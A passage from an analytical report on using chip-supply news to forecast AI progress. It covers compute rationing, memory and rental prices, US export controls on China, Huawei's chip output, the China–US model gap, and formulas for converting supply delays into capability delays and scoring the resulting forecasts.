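AI subscribers rarely see these price changes. Epoch AI notes that the major providers have mostly kept their subscription prices the same and added more expensive tiers. A developer short of chips is more likely to reduce what each subscriber can use than to raise the price.

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic cut usage quotas during peak hours and encouraged customers to work at other times. It raised the quotas in May, when it agreed to rent Colossus 1.

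Rationing can also take the form of worse service. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes frequent outages at Anthropic and at least three occasions when botched attempts to free up computing capacity made its coding agent, Claude Code, less capable. Anthropic took more than a month to fix one of these problems. Outages are weaker evidence of scarcity than quotas, because software faults can cause them even when chips are plentiful.

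A delayed or restricted launch is harder still to interpret. A developer may offer a new model to only a few customers because it lacks the chips to serve everyone, because it worries about misuse, or both. A chip shortage is a more convincing explanation if the developer also cuts quotas on existing models or widens access soon after new capacity opens.

### Did suppliers give early warning?

The table compares memory makers' statements with the rental market.

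| Date | Memory makers | Rental market |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | SK hynix calls all its memory for 2026 "virtually sold out" | One-year H100 contracts at a low of $1.70 an hour |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | Micron has committed its entire HBM supply for 2026 | H100 contracts pass $2 by late January |
| March and April 2026 | SK hynix expects demand to exceed supply for at least three years | H100 contracts reach $2.35; customers have booked all new capacity until August or September |
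| October 2026 | SK hynix calls its DRAM "effectively sold out" through 2029 | H200 rents have more than doubled since January |

SK hynix said in October 2025 that ordinary DRAM and flash memory had now sold out as well as HBM, which had been sold out since 2023. About three months later, H100 rental contracts passed $2 an hour.

SemiAnalysis describes how rising memory prices could have raised the price of renting AI chips. Memory prices jumped in January 2026, and DDR5 contract prices were on course to reach about five times their level a year earlier. Server makers then raised the price of AI servers by more than their own costs had risen. Some cloud companies postponed or abandoned installations in response, which left fewer chips to rent.

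But demand also grew quickly in those months, and could by itself explain much of the rise. Anthropic's annualised revenue went from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $25 billion by early April. SemiAnalysis also cites image and video generation and groups of agents working together as sources of demand. Nobody could have predicted from a memory maker's statement about its output how fast customers would take up these products. The October 2026 statement came too late to warn of that year's price rises, but it may still help predict rents in 2027.

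### More output from the same chips

Better software can increase serving capacity without new hardware. One method, speculative decoding, uses a small model to guess the next few tokens and the large model to check them in one pass, so the large model reads its weights once for several tokens instead of once for each. Epoch AI estimates that this raises total throughput by a factor of 1.6 to 2. TechBriefly's *Nvidia reports 50x throughput gain for Blackwell Ultra in agentic AI push* (2026) reports that throughput per GPU doubled at some response speeds between October 2025 and February 2026, helped by improvements to Nvidia's software.

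Smaller models have also become good enough for work that used to need large ones. The price of a fixed level of capability falls about 13-fold a year, according to an Epoch AI analysis reported in Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*. The analysis tracks the cost of answering one question with a model that scores at least 81.25% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. The same rate of decline may not apply to long agent tasks, and customers who always want the newest model benefit less.

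Token use is growing faster than hardware capacity. Epoch AI finds that the number of tokens processed at Google and across all providers has grown about tenfold a year, while it expects capacity to serve a fixed model to grow 3.4-fold a year. A forecast of token use based on hardware growth alone would have been far too low. Some of the extra tokens probably came from smaller models and better software, so the two rates don't measure the same service.

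The gap in growth rates gives a rough estimate of when a shortage would begin:

years until shortage = log(supply ÷ demand) ÷ log(demand growth ÷ supply growth)

Epoch AI estimates that the world's GB200s and GB300s could have produced 20 billion output tokens a second at the end of 2025 when serving requests with short contexts. It puts possible demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. If demand started at 4 billion, it would overtake supply after about 1.5 years, or about 4.2 years if software also doubled each chip's output every year. With contexts of 128,000 tokens, the same chips could produce only 500 million tokens a second, so there could already be a shortage of capacity for long agent tasks while ordinary chat still had spare capacity.

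These figures are rough. The supply estimate could be too low because it leaves out the chips that made up about 60% of the world's computing power, or too high because it assumes that every GB200 and GB300 is used to serve customers rather than to train models. The top of the demand range assumes that every software engineer who uses AI daily would use as much AI as some Apple engineers are allowed to.

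### Using rents to read supply news

More chips lead to more usage only while customers are waiting for them. Chip rental prices help a forecaster judge whether customers are waiting. If rental prices rise while shipments are growing, as they did for most of 2026, customers will probably use new capacity as soon as it opens. If rental prices fall, some of the new chips may sit idle, and customers' spending becomes a better guide to usage than shipments are.

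In late November SpaceX cut the hourly rent on Blackwell chips for smaller customers from about $15 to between $10 and $12, according to a SemiAnalysis report cited by Sen in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. SemiAnalysis also reported that Anthropic won't renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX was offering those chips for early 2027 at around $5 an hour, below the market price of $6.53. Musk had said the week before that Anthropic would probably keep renting from SpaceX.

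The cuts could be an early sign of weaker demand, but SpaceX had its own reasons to lower prices. It plans to install newer Nvidia chips in 2027 and wants to fill its short leases before then, and the new rates are close to what its largest customers already paid. Elsewhere in the market, the B200's rental price rose 4.7% to $9.52 an hour in the week to 28 November, while the B300's fell 5.7% to $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

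A broad fall in prices over several months would be much stronger evidence than one company's discount. S&P Global Energy has begun publishing daily rental prices for the H100, H200, B200 and B300, per GPU-hour and per million output tokens. Comparing the two could help distinguish a chip shortage from better software, which lowers the cost per token even when the hourly rent stays the same. The series is too new to test against past supplier announcements.

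## Adjusting for export rules: the case of China

Export rules can change who buys memory and accelerators without changing how much of them the industry makes. Customers who expect a ban buy early, so sales jump before the deadline and drop after it. If a chip designer can no longer deliver its stock, it records a loss, which can look like falling demand. Chips sold to a company in one country may also be used by a developer in another.

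The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes these rules, most of which concern China. It first restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022 and tightened the limits a year later. The table lists the later decisions that matter most for a forecast. The 2025 dates come from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The 2026 dates come from Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

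| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2024 | The US limits exports of advanced HBM to China, with full compliance due on 31 December |
| April 2025 | The US requires a licence for Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for China |
| July 2025 | The US allows H20 sales again, and China then restricts imports of the chip |
| 15 January 2026 | The US begins to consider H200 exports case by case instead of normally refusing them |
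| 31 May 2026 | The US confirms that its licence rules also cover Chinese-owned companies outside China |
| 19 November 2026 | The US requires licences for renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil |

The December 2024 rule was the first to limit HBM exports to China as a whole, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. Earlier rules focused on processors, so Chinese firms could still buy huge amounts of memory.

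The November 2026 rule closed a different gap by restricting remote access to chips. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence to give a Chinese company access to computing power equivalent to more than about 750 H100s, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

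Permission to export doesn't guarantee sales. The Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the January rule could allow up to a million chips into China. But exporters must certify that US customers have enough supply, and Nvidia's guidance in November still excluded sales of data-centre compute to China. A forecaster should count these chips only after their sale is reported.

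### Samsung's shipments before the HBM deadline

Samsung sent 7 million HBM stacks to China in the month between the announcement of the HBM limits and the compliance date, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). By their count, that was more than 60% of the HBM Samsung supplied directly to China. Epoch AI values the shipments at about $1.4 billion. Buyers had expected the rule. Taipei Times (2024) reported in August 2024 that Chinese companies, including Tencent, were stockpiling Samsung's HBM.

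Anyone who treated those shipments as normal demand would have forecast far too many accelerators for early 2025. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading accelerator that year, uses eight of these stacks. If a fifth of the chips fail in packaging, 7 million stacks yield 700,000 working ones. HBM normally reaches customers inside an accelerator about two months after packaging begins, so the whole batch might have seemed due by the spring.

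Huawei used the memory over about two years instead. Epoch AI estimates how long China's whole stockpile lasted, assuming Huawei received 80% of it.

| Step | HBM stacks |
|---|---|
| China's stockpile from all suppliers | 13.0 million |
| Huawei's share | 10.4 million |
| Used for Ascend chips in late 2024 and 2025 | 7.6 million |
| Left for 2026 | 2.8 million |

The last 2.8 million stacks could supply about 280,000 more 910Cs, so some memory that Samsung shipped in December 2024 was still going into new accelerators in 2026.

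The quarter after the deadline could have misled a forecaster the other way. Sales to China collapsed in early 2025, while US chip designers were buying more HBM than ever. Samsung couldn't simply redirect the memory to them, because the stockpile was mostly HBM2E, an older generation. Patel and colleagues say Samsung had sold so much to China because it had failed to get its HBM into Western accelerators. Averaging the quarters on either side of a deadline removes part of the distortion, and looking at sales outside China removes more.

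### Nvidia's H20 charge

Epoch AI estimates that chips designed for China made up about 15% of Nvidia's sales while Nvidia could legally export them. When the US began to require a licence for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a charge for inventory it could no longer deliver.

In the quarter to July 2025, Nvidia sold no H20s in China, and its data-centre compute revenue fell 1% to $33.8 billion, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Total H20 sales fell by $4 billion, to about $650 million. Compute revenue excluding the H20 rose about 12%.

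| Revenue | Quarter to April 2025 | Quarter to July 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data-centre compute | $34.1 billion | $33.8 billion | −1% |
| H20 | $4.6 billion | $0.65 billion | −86% |
| Everything else | $29.5 billion | $33.2 billion | +12% |

Demand outside China was still growing quickly. Nvidia sold $650 million of H20 chips to customers there, which allowed it to reverse $180 million of the charge.

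The loss was even smaller in computing power. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* estimates that China imported almost $18 billion of H20s before the ban, which provided only about 220,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, $4 billion of H20s provides about 49,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 2% of what Nvidia sold in the following quarter. B300s bought with the same money, at $43,000 each, would provide about 235,000 H100-equivalents.

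### China's share of compute

Epoch AI estimates from customs records and production data that about 10% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, counting chips made there, and 72% in the United States. China received 18% of the chips by number, but they were weaker on average. The US share of compute was between 60% and 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, then rose to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI figures in Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*.

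Other estimates define China's compute differently. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, which leaves out smuggled chips. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, also counts smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It estimates 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, rising to 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

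The largest Chinese and US sites differ even more in computing capacity than the national totals do. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest US site.

Even so, Horinger could in principle train a competitive model. At 40% of peak speed, it would complete 10^26 operations in about 36 days. According to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Training would probably take longer than 36 days because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but couldn't complete a run and went back to Nvidia chips.

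### Huawei's chips

Chip counts greatly overstate Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million accelerators. Measured by computing power, Huawei's chips would equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million, which puts Huawei at less than 4% of Nvidia's total. The newest Ascend, the 950, has about half the 8-bit speed of an H100.

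In September 2025 Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascend chips in 2026 unless it obtained more foreign HBM. They expected CXMT, China's main memory maker, to produce enough HBM for only 250,000 to 300,000 of them. Epoch AI's estimate for Chinese-made HBM is similar, but its total is much higher because Huawei has other sources of memory.

| Memory | Ascends in 2026 |
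|---|---|
| Slower memory in place of HBM | 750,000 |
| HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Huawei designed one version of the 950 to use memory with half the bandwidth of the 910C's, which suits processing prompts but makes generating text slower. Patel and colleagues were right about the HBM shortage but underestimated the number of chips because Huawei changed the product.

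Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then has only Chinese-made HBM, its output of computing power could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggled HBM or slower memory would raise that figure, but Epoch AI's smuggling estimates are speculative.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Most estimates of the gap measure how long ago US models reached the level Chinese models have now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 contrasts this with a forecast of how long Chinese models will take to reach today's US level. Either gap can jump when one company releases a model, even if the underlying rates of progress haven't changed.

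The table gives four recent estimates. The second comes from Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, and the last two come from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

| Estimate | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, using models up to late 2025 | Chinese and US models on the ECI | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Institute for Progress, by October 2026 | Chinese and US models on the ECI | About 6.5 months |
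| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight models and the frontier | 3 to 6 months |
| Tom's Hardware, late 2026 | Chinese and Western models | Could grow to 9 months |

A gap of about half a year seems small when the US has many times more compute. But better methods and larger training runs together improve models so quickly that even a large difference in compute amounts to a fairly short delay. If both countries had the same methods, the expected gap would be:

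gap in years = log(US compute ÷ Chinese compute) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)

Effective compute grows by the growth in training compute multiplied by algorithmic progress. The yearly rates used earlier, fivefold and sixfold, give 30-fold growth a year. The Institute for Progress estimates that a 16-fold US advantage in training compute should produce a lead of about 13 months, which implies growth of only about 13-fold a year. The table compares the two rates for three estimates of the US advantage. The fivefold advantage appears in AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, and the sevenfold advantage follows from Epoch AI's shares of 72% and 10%.

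| US compute advantage | Gap at 13-fold growth | Gap at 30-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 7.5 months | 5.7 months |
| 7-fold | 9.1 months | 6.9 months |
| 16-fold | 13.0 months | 9.8 months |

If the US has five to seven times as much compute as China, compute alone could account for most or all of the measured gap. If it has 16 times as much, something else must have saved Chinese developers about three to six months. The right ratio is uncertain because companies in both countries divide their chips between training, serving customers and other work, and most don't publish the split.

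Compute could therefore still have a strong effect on capability, even though China's gap is small. But Chinese developers have stayed about half a year behind with a small fraction of US compute, which suggests that a chip shortage would delay a developer by months.

The history of the gap is a weaker test. The US share of new compute rose from about 61% to 78%. If China's share stayed near 10%, the formula predicts that the gap would widen by only about one month at 30-fold growth, which is too small to detect in a series that has ranged from 4 to 14 months.

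Export rules do not explain all of China's shortage. Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that Chinese labs also have limited capital. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as US companies did in 2025, and that export controls made compute about 60% more expensive for them. Together, these estimates imply that US companies would have got about 6.4 times as much compute. Lower Chinese spending accounts for three quarters of that gap on a logarithmic scale, although Chinese companies might have spent more if they could have bought better chips.

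### Rented chips, smuggling, distillation and efficiency

Chinese developers have more compute than the chips inside China provide, because they also use chips abroad. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that rented overseas chips could make up a quarter of China's capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Patel and colleagues report that ByteDance trained its Seed models in the United States. Import records place the chips it used in the US, although the models are Chinese.

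Smuggling also causes chips to be counted in the wrong country. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. It combined two methods: one adds up alleged diversions from indictments and news investigations, then corrects for undetected cases, and the other multiplies the number of sellers in China by how much each one sells. The 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling goes undetected. Nvidia's revenue already includes these chips, so a forecaster should move them from another country's total to China's without changing the world total.

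A developer can also save compute through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. In September 2026, Anthropic attributed nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot says the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from changes to the architecture. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation closes about half of the gap that compute alone would produce. As the previous table showed, that estimate depends heavily on the assumed 16-fold advantage.

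Anthropic argues that a lack of compute is what holds Chinese labs back, and that they stay close to US labs through distillation and loopholes in export rules. Anthropic competes with these labs and wants the US to close the loopholes, so its account needs outside support. Ideas can also spread when researchers change employers or reconstruct another lab's methods from public information, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes.

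Chinese developers have strong reasons to use scarce chips efficiently. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 Nvidia H800s, according to Heim and Huang in *DeepSeek*. They point out that better methods let a small developer match existing capabilities but also let a developer with more chips go further. If US labs can adopt the same methods, efficiency helps Chinese models keep improving but may not bring them closer to the frontier.

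Leaderboard scores may also fail to show how a shortage affects customers. In 2025 Moonshot's Kimi K2 topped global leaderboards, but the company acknowledged complaints that the model was very slow. DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model to avoid similar problems, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*.

### Moonshot's next model

The November 2026 rule may provide a better test, because it could take more compute away from some Chinese developers than from others. Moonshot usually goes six months between major releases, but expects that to become 12 or more if it loses all overseas computing power, according to a person with knowledge of its operations quoted by The Business Times. The company released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. On that schedule K4 would arrive in January 2027, but the same person expects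 it around the middle of that year.

The rule has already affected where chips are used. Moonshot reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, and Tom's Hardware describes spare capacity in the region. Other customers may rent those chips, so this isn't evidence that worldwide demand has fallen.

Moonshot's forecast can be confirmed only if the company loses its access. Some existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, and BIS will decide case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Moonshot is also looking for computing power in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors. If it finds enough computing power, K4 could arrive on time without disproving the forecast.

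If Moonshot loses access, K4 should appear no earlier than July 2027. Updates such as K3.1 Pro shouldn't count as major releases, because counting them could make the company appear to have kept its old schedule. K4's capability matters too, since Moonshot could release a weaker model on time. K4's ECI score would show whether Moonshot had fallen further behind the US frontier.

A delay at Moonshot alone could have many causes, so it helps to compare it with other Chinese developers. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, says Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas Nvidia chips, whereas others train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese chips. If Moonshot and Alibaba slow down much more than the others, lost compute is the likely reason, but if all of them slow down, tighter defences against distillation may be responsible. Z.ai had already missed its November target for GLM-5.5, partly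 because of those defences, when the new rule had been in force for only about a week.

Whether the late model is an intermediate release or a flagship would also help identify the cause. Chan told VOA that blocking distillation mainly affects post-training for intermediate releases, while losing remote compute affects the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. If Moonshot kept updating K3 on schedule but released K4 six months late, a compute shortage would explain the delay better than blocked distillation.

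## Making a forecast and scoring it

The prediction about Moonshot's K4 names a model and a release window, so anyone can check it later. Most forecasts based on chip news need more work, because the news is about hardware and the target is usually something else. These steps lead from the news to a forecast:

1. Name the target, the date and the source that will settle the question. An example is the highest ECI score of any released model in Epoch AI's list on 31 December 2027.
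2. Extend the target's own trend. The forecasters behind AI 2027, a detailed scenario from April 2025, put the current rise in the ECI at 15 points a year in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Starting from Claude Fable 5's 162.5 in June 2026, that gives about 186 for the end of 2027. A newer score would be a better starting point.
3. Convert the announcement into a change in compute. Estimate how many H100-equivalents buyers would have had without the news and how many they will have now, including replacement chips.
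4. Apply the delay and the lab's share. Chips that ship today affect models released 7 to 18 months later, and bigger projects need longer planning. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a lead time of about zero for renting less than $30 million of GPUs, but several years for building large data centres and chip factories. Then estimate how much of the change reaches the labs in question.
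5. Multiply the resulting delay by the part of progress that comes from compute.
6. Widen the range to allow for surprises unrelated to chips. The author of Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) forecast METR's time horizon in mid-January and found the number clearly too low by early March.
7. Record the forecast, with the trend-only forecast next to it, before any results come in. Metaculus' *What will be the total AI compute capacity on January 1, 2028* (2025) closes to forecasts on 31 December 2027 but allows another year to settle the answer, which gives estimates of chip sales time to appear.

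### The delay formula

Suppose the logarithm of compute rises by *g* each year, and each unit of that rise adds *a* points of capability. Algorithmic progress adds another *b* points a year. Starting from a level K, capability after *t* years is:

capability = K + a·g·t + b·t

The yearly pace is r = a·g + b, and compute's share of it is s = a·g ÷ r. If all compute arrives *d* years late, labs at time *t* have only what the original schedule would have given them at t − d. Algorithmic progress continues as before:

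capability = K + a·g·(t − d) + b·t = K + r·(t − s·d)

This is the original path moved later by s × d. If compute accounts for half of progress, a three-month delay to all compute sets progress back about six weeks, or 1.9 ECI points at the current pace.

The formula assumes that multiplying compute by a given factor always adds the same amount of capability. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* uses the same assumption for the ECI. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) tested a version of it on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in size but share nearly the same training method. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and a single slope explained about 91% of the variation within the families. The line flattened somewhat for the largest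 models, so extra compute may add less capability at that scale than the formula implies.

The formula also assumes that algorithmic progress continues without the missing chips. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments, so it eventually falls behind by *d* as well, and capability is delayed by the full three months. They estimate that algorithmic progress adjusts with a half-life of months, so even in their model a brief interruption would at first set capability back by less than the full delay.

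A lasting slowdown has a larger effect than a single late delivery because the delay keeps growing. If compute grows at half its usual rate on a logarithmic scale for two years, it ends up a year behind schedule, which delays progress by six months when *s* is one half. Under OpenAI's projected slowdown, Whitfill and colleagues find that models reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. Their web tool converts any path of future compute into a path for the time horizon.

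### The Rubin slip

In November Nomura removed 390,000 Rubin chips from its 2026 forecast. The formula needs a delay to all compute, but most chips were on time. A partial shortfall can be converted by asking how much earlier the original schedule would have reached the reduced total:

d = log(planned compute ÷ actual compute) ÷ log(yearly growth)

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, projected that a Rubin would have about six times the 16-bit speed of an H100. At that rate, the missing chips amount to 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Chip designers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, roughly 13 million of them during that year. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times as large, the total should reach about 53 million by the end of the year. The missing chips are a little over 4% of that:

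d = log(53 ÷ 50.7) ÷ log(53 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.046 years, or 17 days

If *s* is one half, capability falls about eight days behind, or 0.3 ECI points. The true loss could be smaller, because some buyers probably received Blackwell chips instead.

A lab that had counted on Rubin would lose more. If OpenAI's compute quadruples in 2026, as it did in each of the two previous years, it will end the year with about 7 million H100-equivalents. If it had expected to get a quarter of the missing Rubins, it would be about 8% short, which is equivalent to a 23-day delay and would set progress back by about 12 days. Other companies may be more exposed. Nomura thinks SpaceX and smaller AI cloud companies could buy 55% to 60% of Nvidia's racks in 2027, according to EconoTimes, though labs will rent some of those racks.

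The uncertainty in the trend is far larger than any of these effects. According to akimakimov, in *AGI Progress Journal*, METR estimated in February 2026 that the time horizon had doubled every 122.6 days since 2023, with an interval from 99.6 to 149.1 days. An eightfold increase takes three doublings, or about 10 months at the fast end and 15 at the slow end, so a difference of eight days hardly matters. A single release can also move the frontier much further than the Rubin slip. *Over eight months of progress in two* describes the gain from the first Mythos model alone.

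The late chips should arrive in early 2027, and Nomura's two-year total for racks went up. A forecast for models released in 2028 might therefore need a small upward adjustment.

### A year-long halt at TSMC

Some supply news should change a forecast a great deal, such as news that an earthquake or blockade would stop TSMC's production for all of 2027. Dean puts the company's share of its market at about 90%, and other manufacturers couldn't quickly replace its output.

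Without the halt, if sales grew 2.5-fold again, they would add about 82 million H100-equivalents in 2027 and bring the total to 135 million. If only a tenth of those 82 million arrived, the total would be 61 million, and compute would be about 10 months behind schedule at the end of the year. The table compares this with the other cases, including a similar halt at SK hynix, which Dean estimated had about 60% of the HBM market. The SK hynix case assumes that Samsung and Micron couldn't make up any of the loss.

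| Event | Equivalent delay to all compute | Lost progress, s = 0.2 | Lost progress, s = 0.5 | Lost progress, s = 0.8 | ECI points lost, s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All compute three months late | 13 weeks | 2.6 weeks | 6.5 weeks | 10.4 weeks | 1.9 |
| Rubin slip | 17 days | 3 days | 8 days | 14 days | 0.3 |
| SK hynix stops for a year | 5.8 months | 1.2 months | 2.9 months | 4.6 months | 3.6 |
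| TSMC stops for a year | 10.1 months | 2.0 months | 5.1 months | 8.1 months | 6.3 |

The choice of *s* makes no practical difference to the Rubin forecast, which stays within two weeks of the trend, but it changes the forecast for the TSMC halt by six months. A forecaster would need to choose *s* carefully in that case.

TSMC packages accelerators about two months before they ship, so the first models affected by the halt would appear around autumn 2027, and models trained on new-generation chips might not be affected until the following summer. The trend alone gives an ECI of about 201 by the end of 2028. With *s* at one half, the halt lowers that to about 195, and the difference is twice the usual error in a frontier score.

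The labs could reduce the delay by outbidding other users for compute. If the five largest labs had half of the world's compute when the halt began, taking the other half would double theirs. With the few new chips, their compute would grow about 2.3-fold, instead of fourfold as OpenAI's has been growing. This would delay their compute growth by about five months instead of ten, and set progress back by about two and a half months with *s* at one half. This is the best case, because other companies wouldn't give up all their chips.

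The loss could also be larger than the table shows. In a year-long halt, labs would have to cut experiments, and the halt would last long enough for algorithmic progress to slow. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, the loss would approach the full ten months. Two and a half to ten months is a wide range, but a forecast that extended the trend and ignored the halt would probably be wrong.

### What earlier supply forecasts got right

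*Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, published by Epoch AI in 2024, examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year given limits on power, chips, data and the time needed for training steps that can't happen in parallel. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with power the first constraint and chips the second.

Epoch AI's analysis of chips relied on the kinds of announcement this report describes. TSMC planned to expand packaging by 60% a year, and SK hynix expected HBM demand to grow at the same rate. From these and other figures, Epoch AI projected that accelerator production would grow by 30% to 100% a year. The planned training run needed almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one lab could get at most a fifth of production, chipmakers would have to produce about 100 million for that lab to have enough.

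That part has held up well so far. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the world's total will pass 100 million during 2027. The study also forecast that packaging and HBM, not wafers, would limit production in the near term, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists the same two bottlenecks for 2025. Epoch AI's capability forecast was looser. It suggested that AI might advance as much by 2030 as it had between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and nobody can score that yet.

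Dean's forecast, written for AI 2027 in April 2025, is easier to check because it gives figures for each year. The next table compares three of those figures, and a benchmark score predicted in the AI 2027 scenario itself, with later estimates from Epoch AI and *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026).

| Quantity | Forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World's AI compute, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | About 20 million sold |
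| Leading lab's average compute in 2025 | 1 million H100-equivalents | About 1.1 million, midway between OpenAI's figures for the start and end of the year |
| Largest training run completed by February 2026 | 4 × 10^27 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP for the largest known run |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |

Dean came close on the amount of hardware but not on the size of the largest training run. The actual size is uncertain because labs keep it secret. The AI Futures Project's best guess in February 2026 was that no leading company had trained anything substantially larger than GPT-4.5, released a year earlier. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone* gives two common explanations for the pause: data centres take time to build, and researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance.

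The scenario overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but so did respondents to a general forecasting survey, who predicted 88% for the end of 2025 when the best model reached 81%. The scenario's miss is therefore not evidence that chip-based forecasts are unusually poor. Overall, the AI Futures Project found that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the scenario's pace. It says most of its uncertainty comes from how much capability a given amount of compute will produce.

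Other supply-based forecasts have had the same problem. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds* projected 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026. Anthropic has since disclosed that most of its 2026 models were below that threshold. Even a forecaster who knew exactly how many chips existed could have been wrong about how many large models labs would train with them.

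### Scoring against the trend

A forecast based on chip news should be judged by how much it improves on the trend. A simple score for a quantity such as compute is:

skill = 1 − |log(forecast ÷ outcome)| ÷ |log(baseline ÷ outcome)|

The baseline is the trend-only forecast. A perfect forecast scores 1, one as accurate as the baseline scores 0, and a less accurate one scores below 0.

Dean's forecast of 18 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025 was only 10% below the later estimate, but it scores about zero because extrapolating the previous year's growth gives the same number. Dean had estimated the world's compute at 4 million at the end of 2023 and 8.5 million a year later, and growth at the same rate would give 8.5 × (8.5 ÷ 4) ≈ 18 million. The detailed model of wafers, packaging and memory was useful for understanding what could limit production, but it did not improve this forecast.

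The close match also hides two errors, because Dean started too high and predicted too little growth. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, which implies a starting point of about 6.7 million. Its estimates typically have a margin of about 1.5 times in either direction, so nobody can tell whether 18 or 20 million was nearer the truth.

For yes-or-no questions, forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower scores are better. Suppose the trend gives a 50% chance that the ECI reaches a certain level by a certain date, and the ECI forecast has a standard deviation of five points. The Rubin slip lowers the chance to about 47%. If that adjustment is right, it improves the average score by only 0.0009, and a forecaster would need more than 4,000 independent questions to distinguish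 the gain from luck. The TSMC halt lowers the chance to about 10%, and a forecaster would need only about nine questions to detect that gain.

Forecasters can't observe 4,000 slips in Rubin's shipment date, so they should score the hardware and capability parts of a forecast separately. Within months, they can check whether the chips shipped and how much compute was sold. If those predictions were right but the capability prediction was wrong, the forecast probably got the delay, the lab's share or *s* wrong, which a single capability score would not show.

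### Common errors

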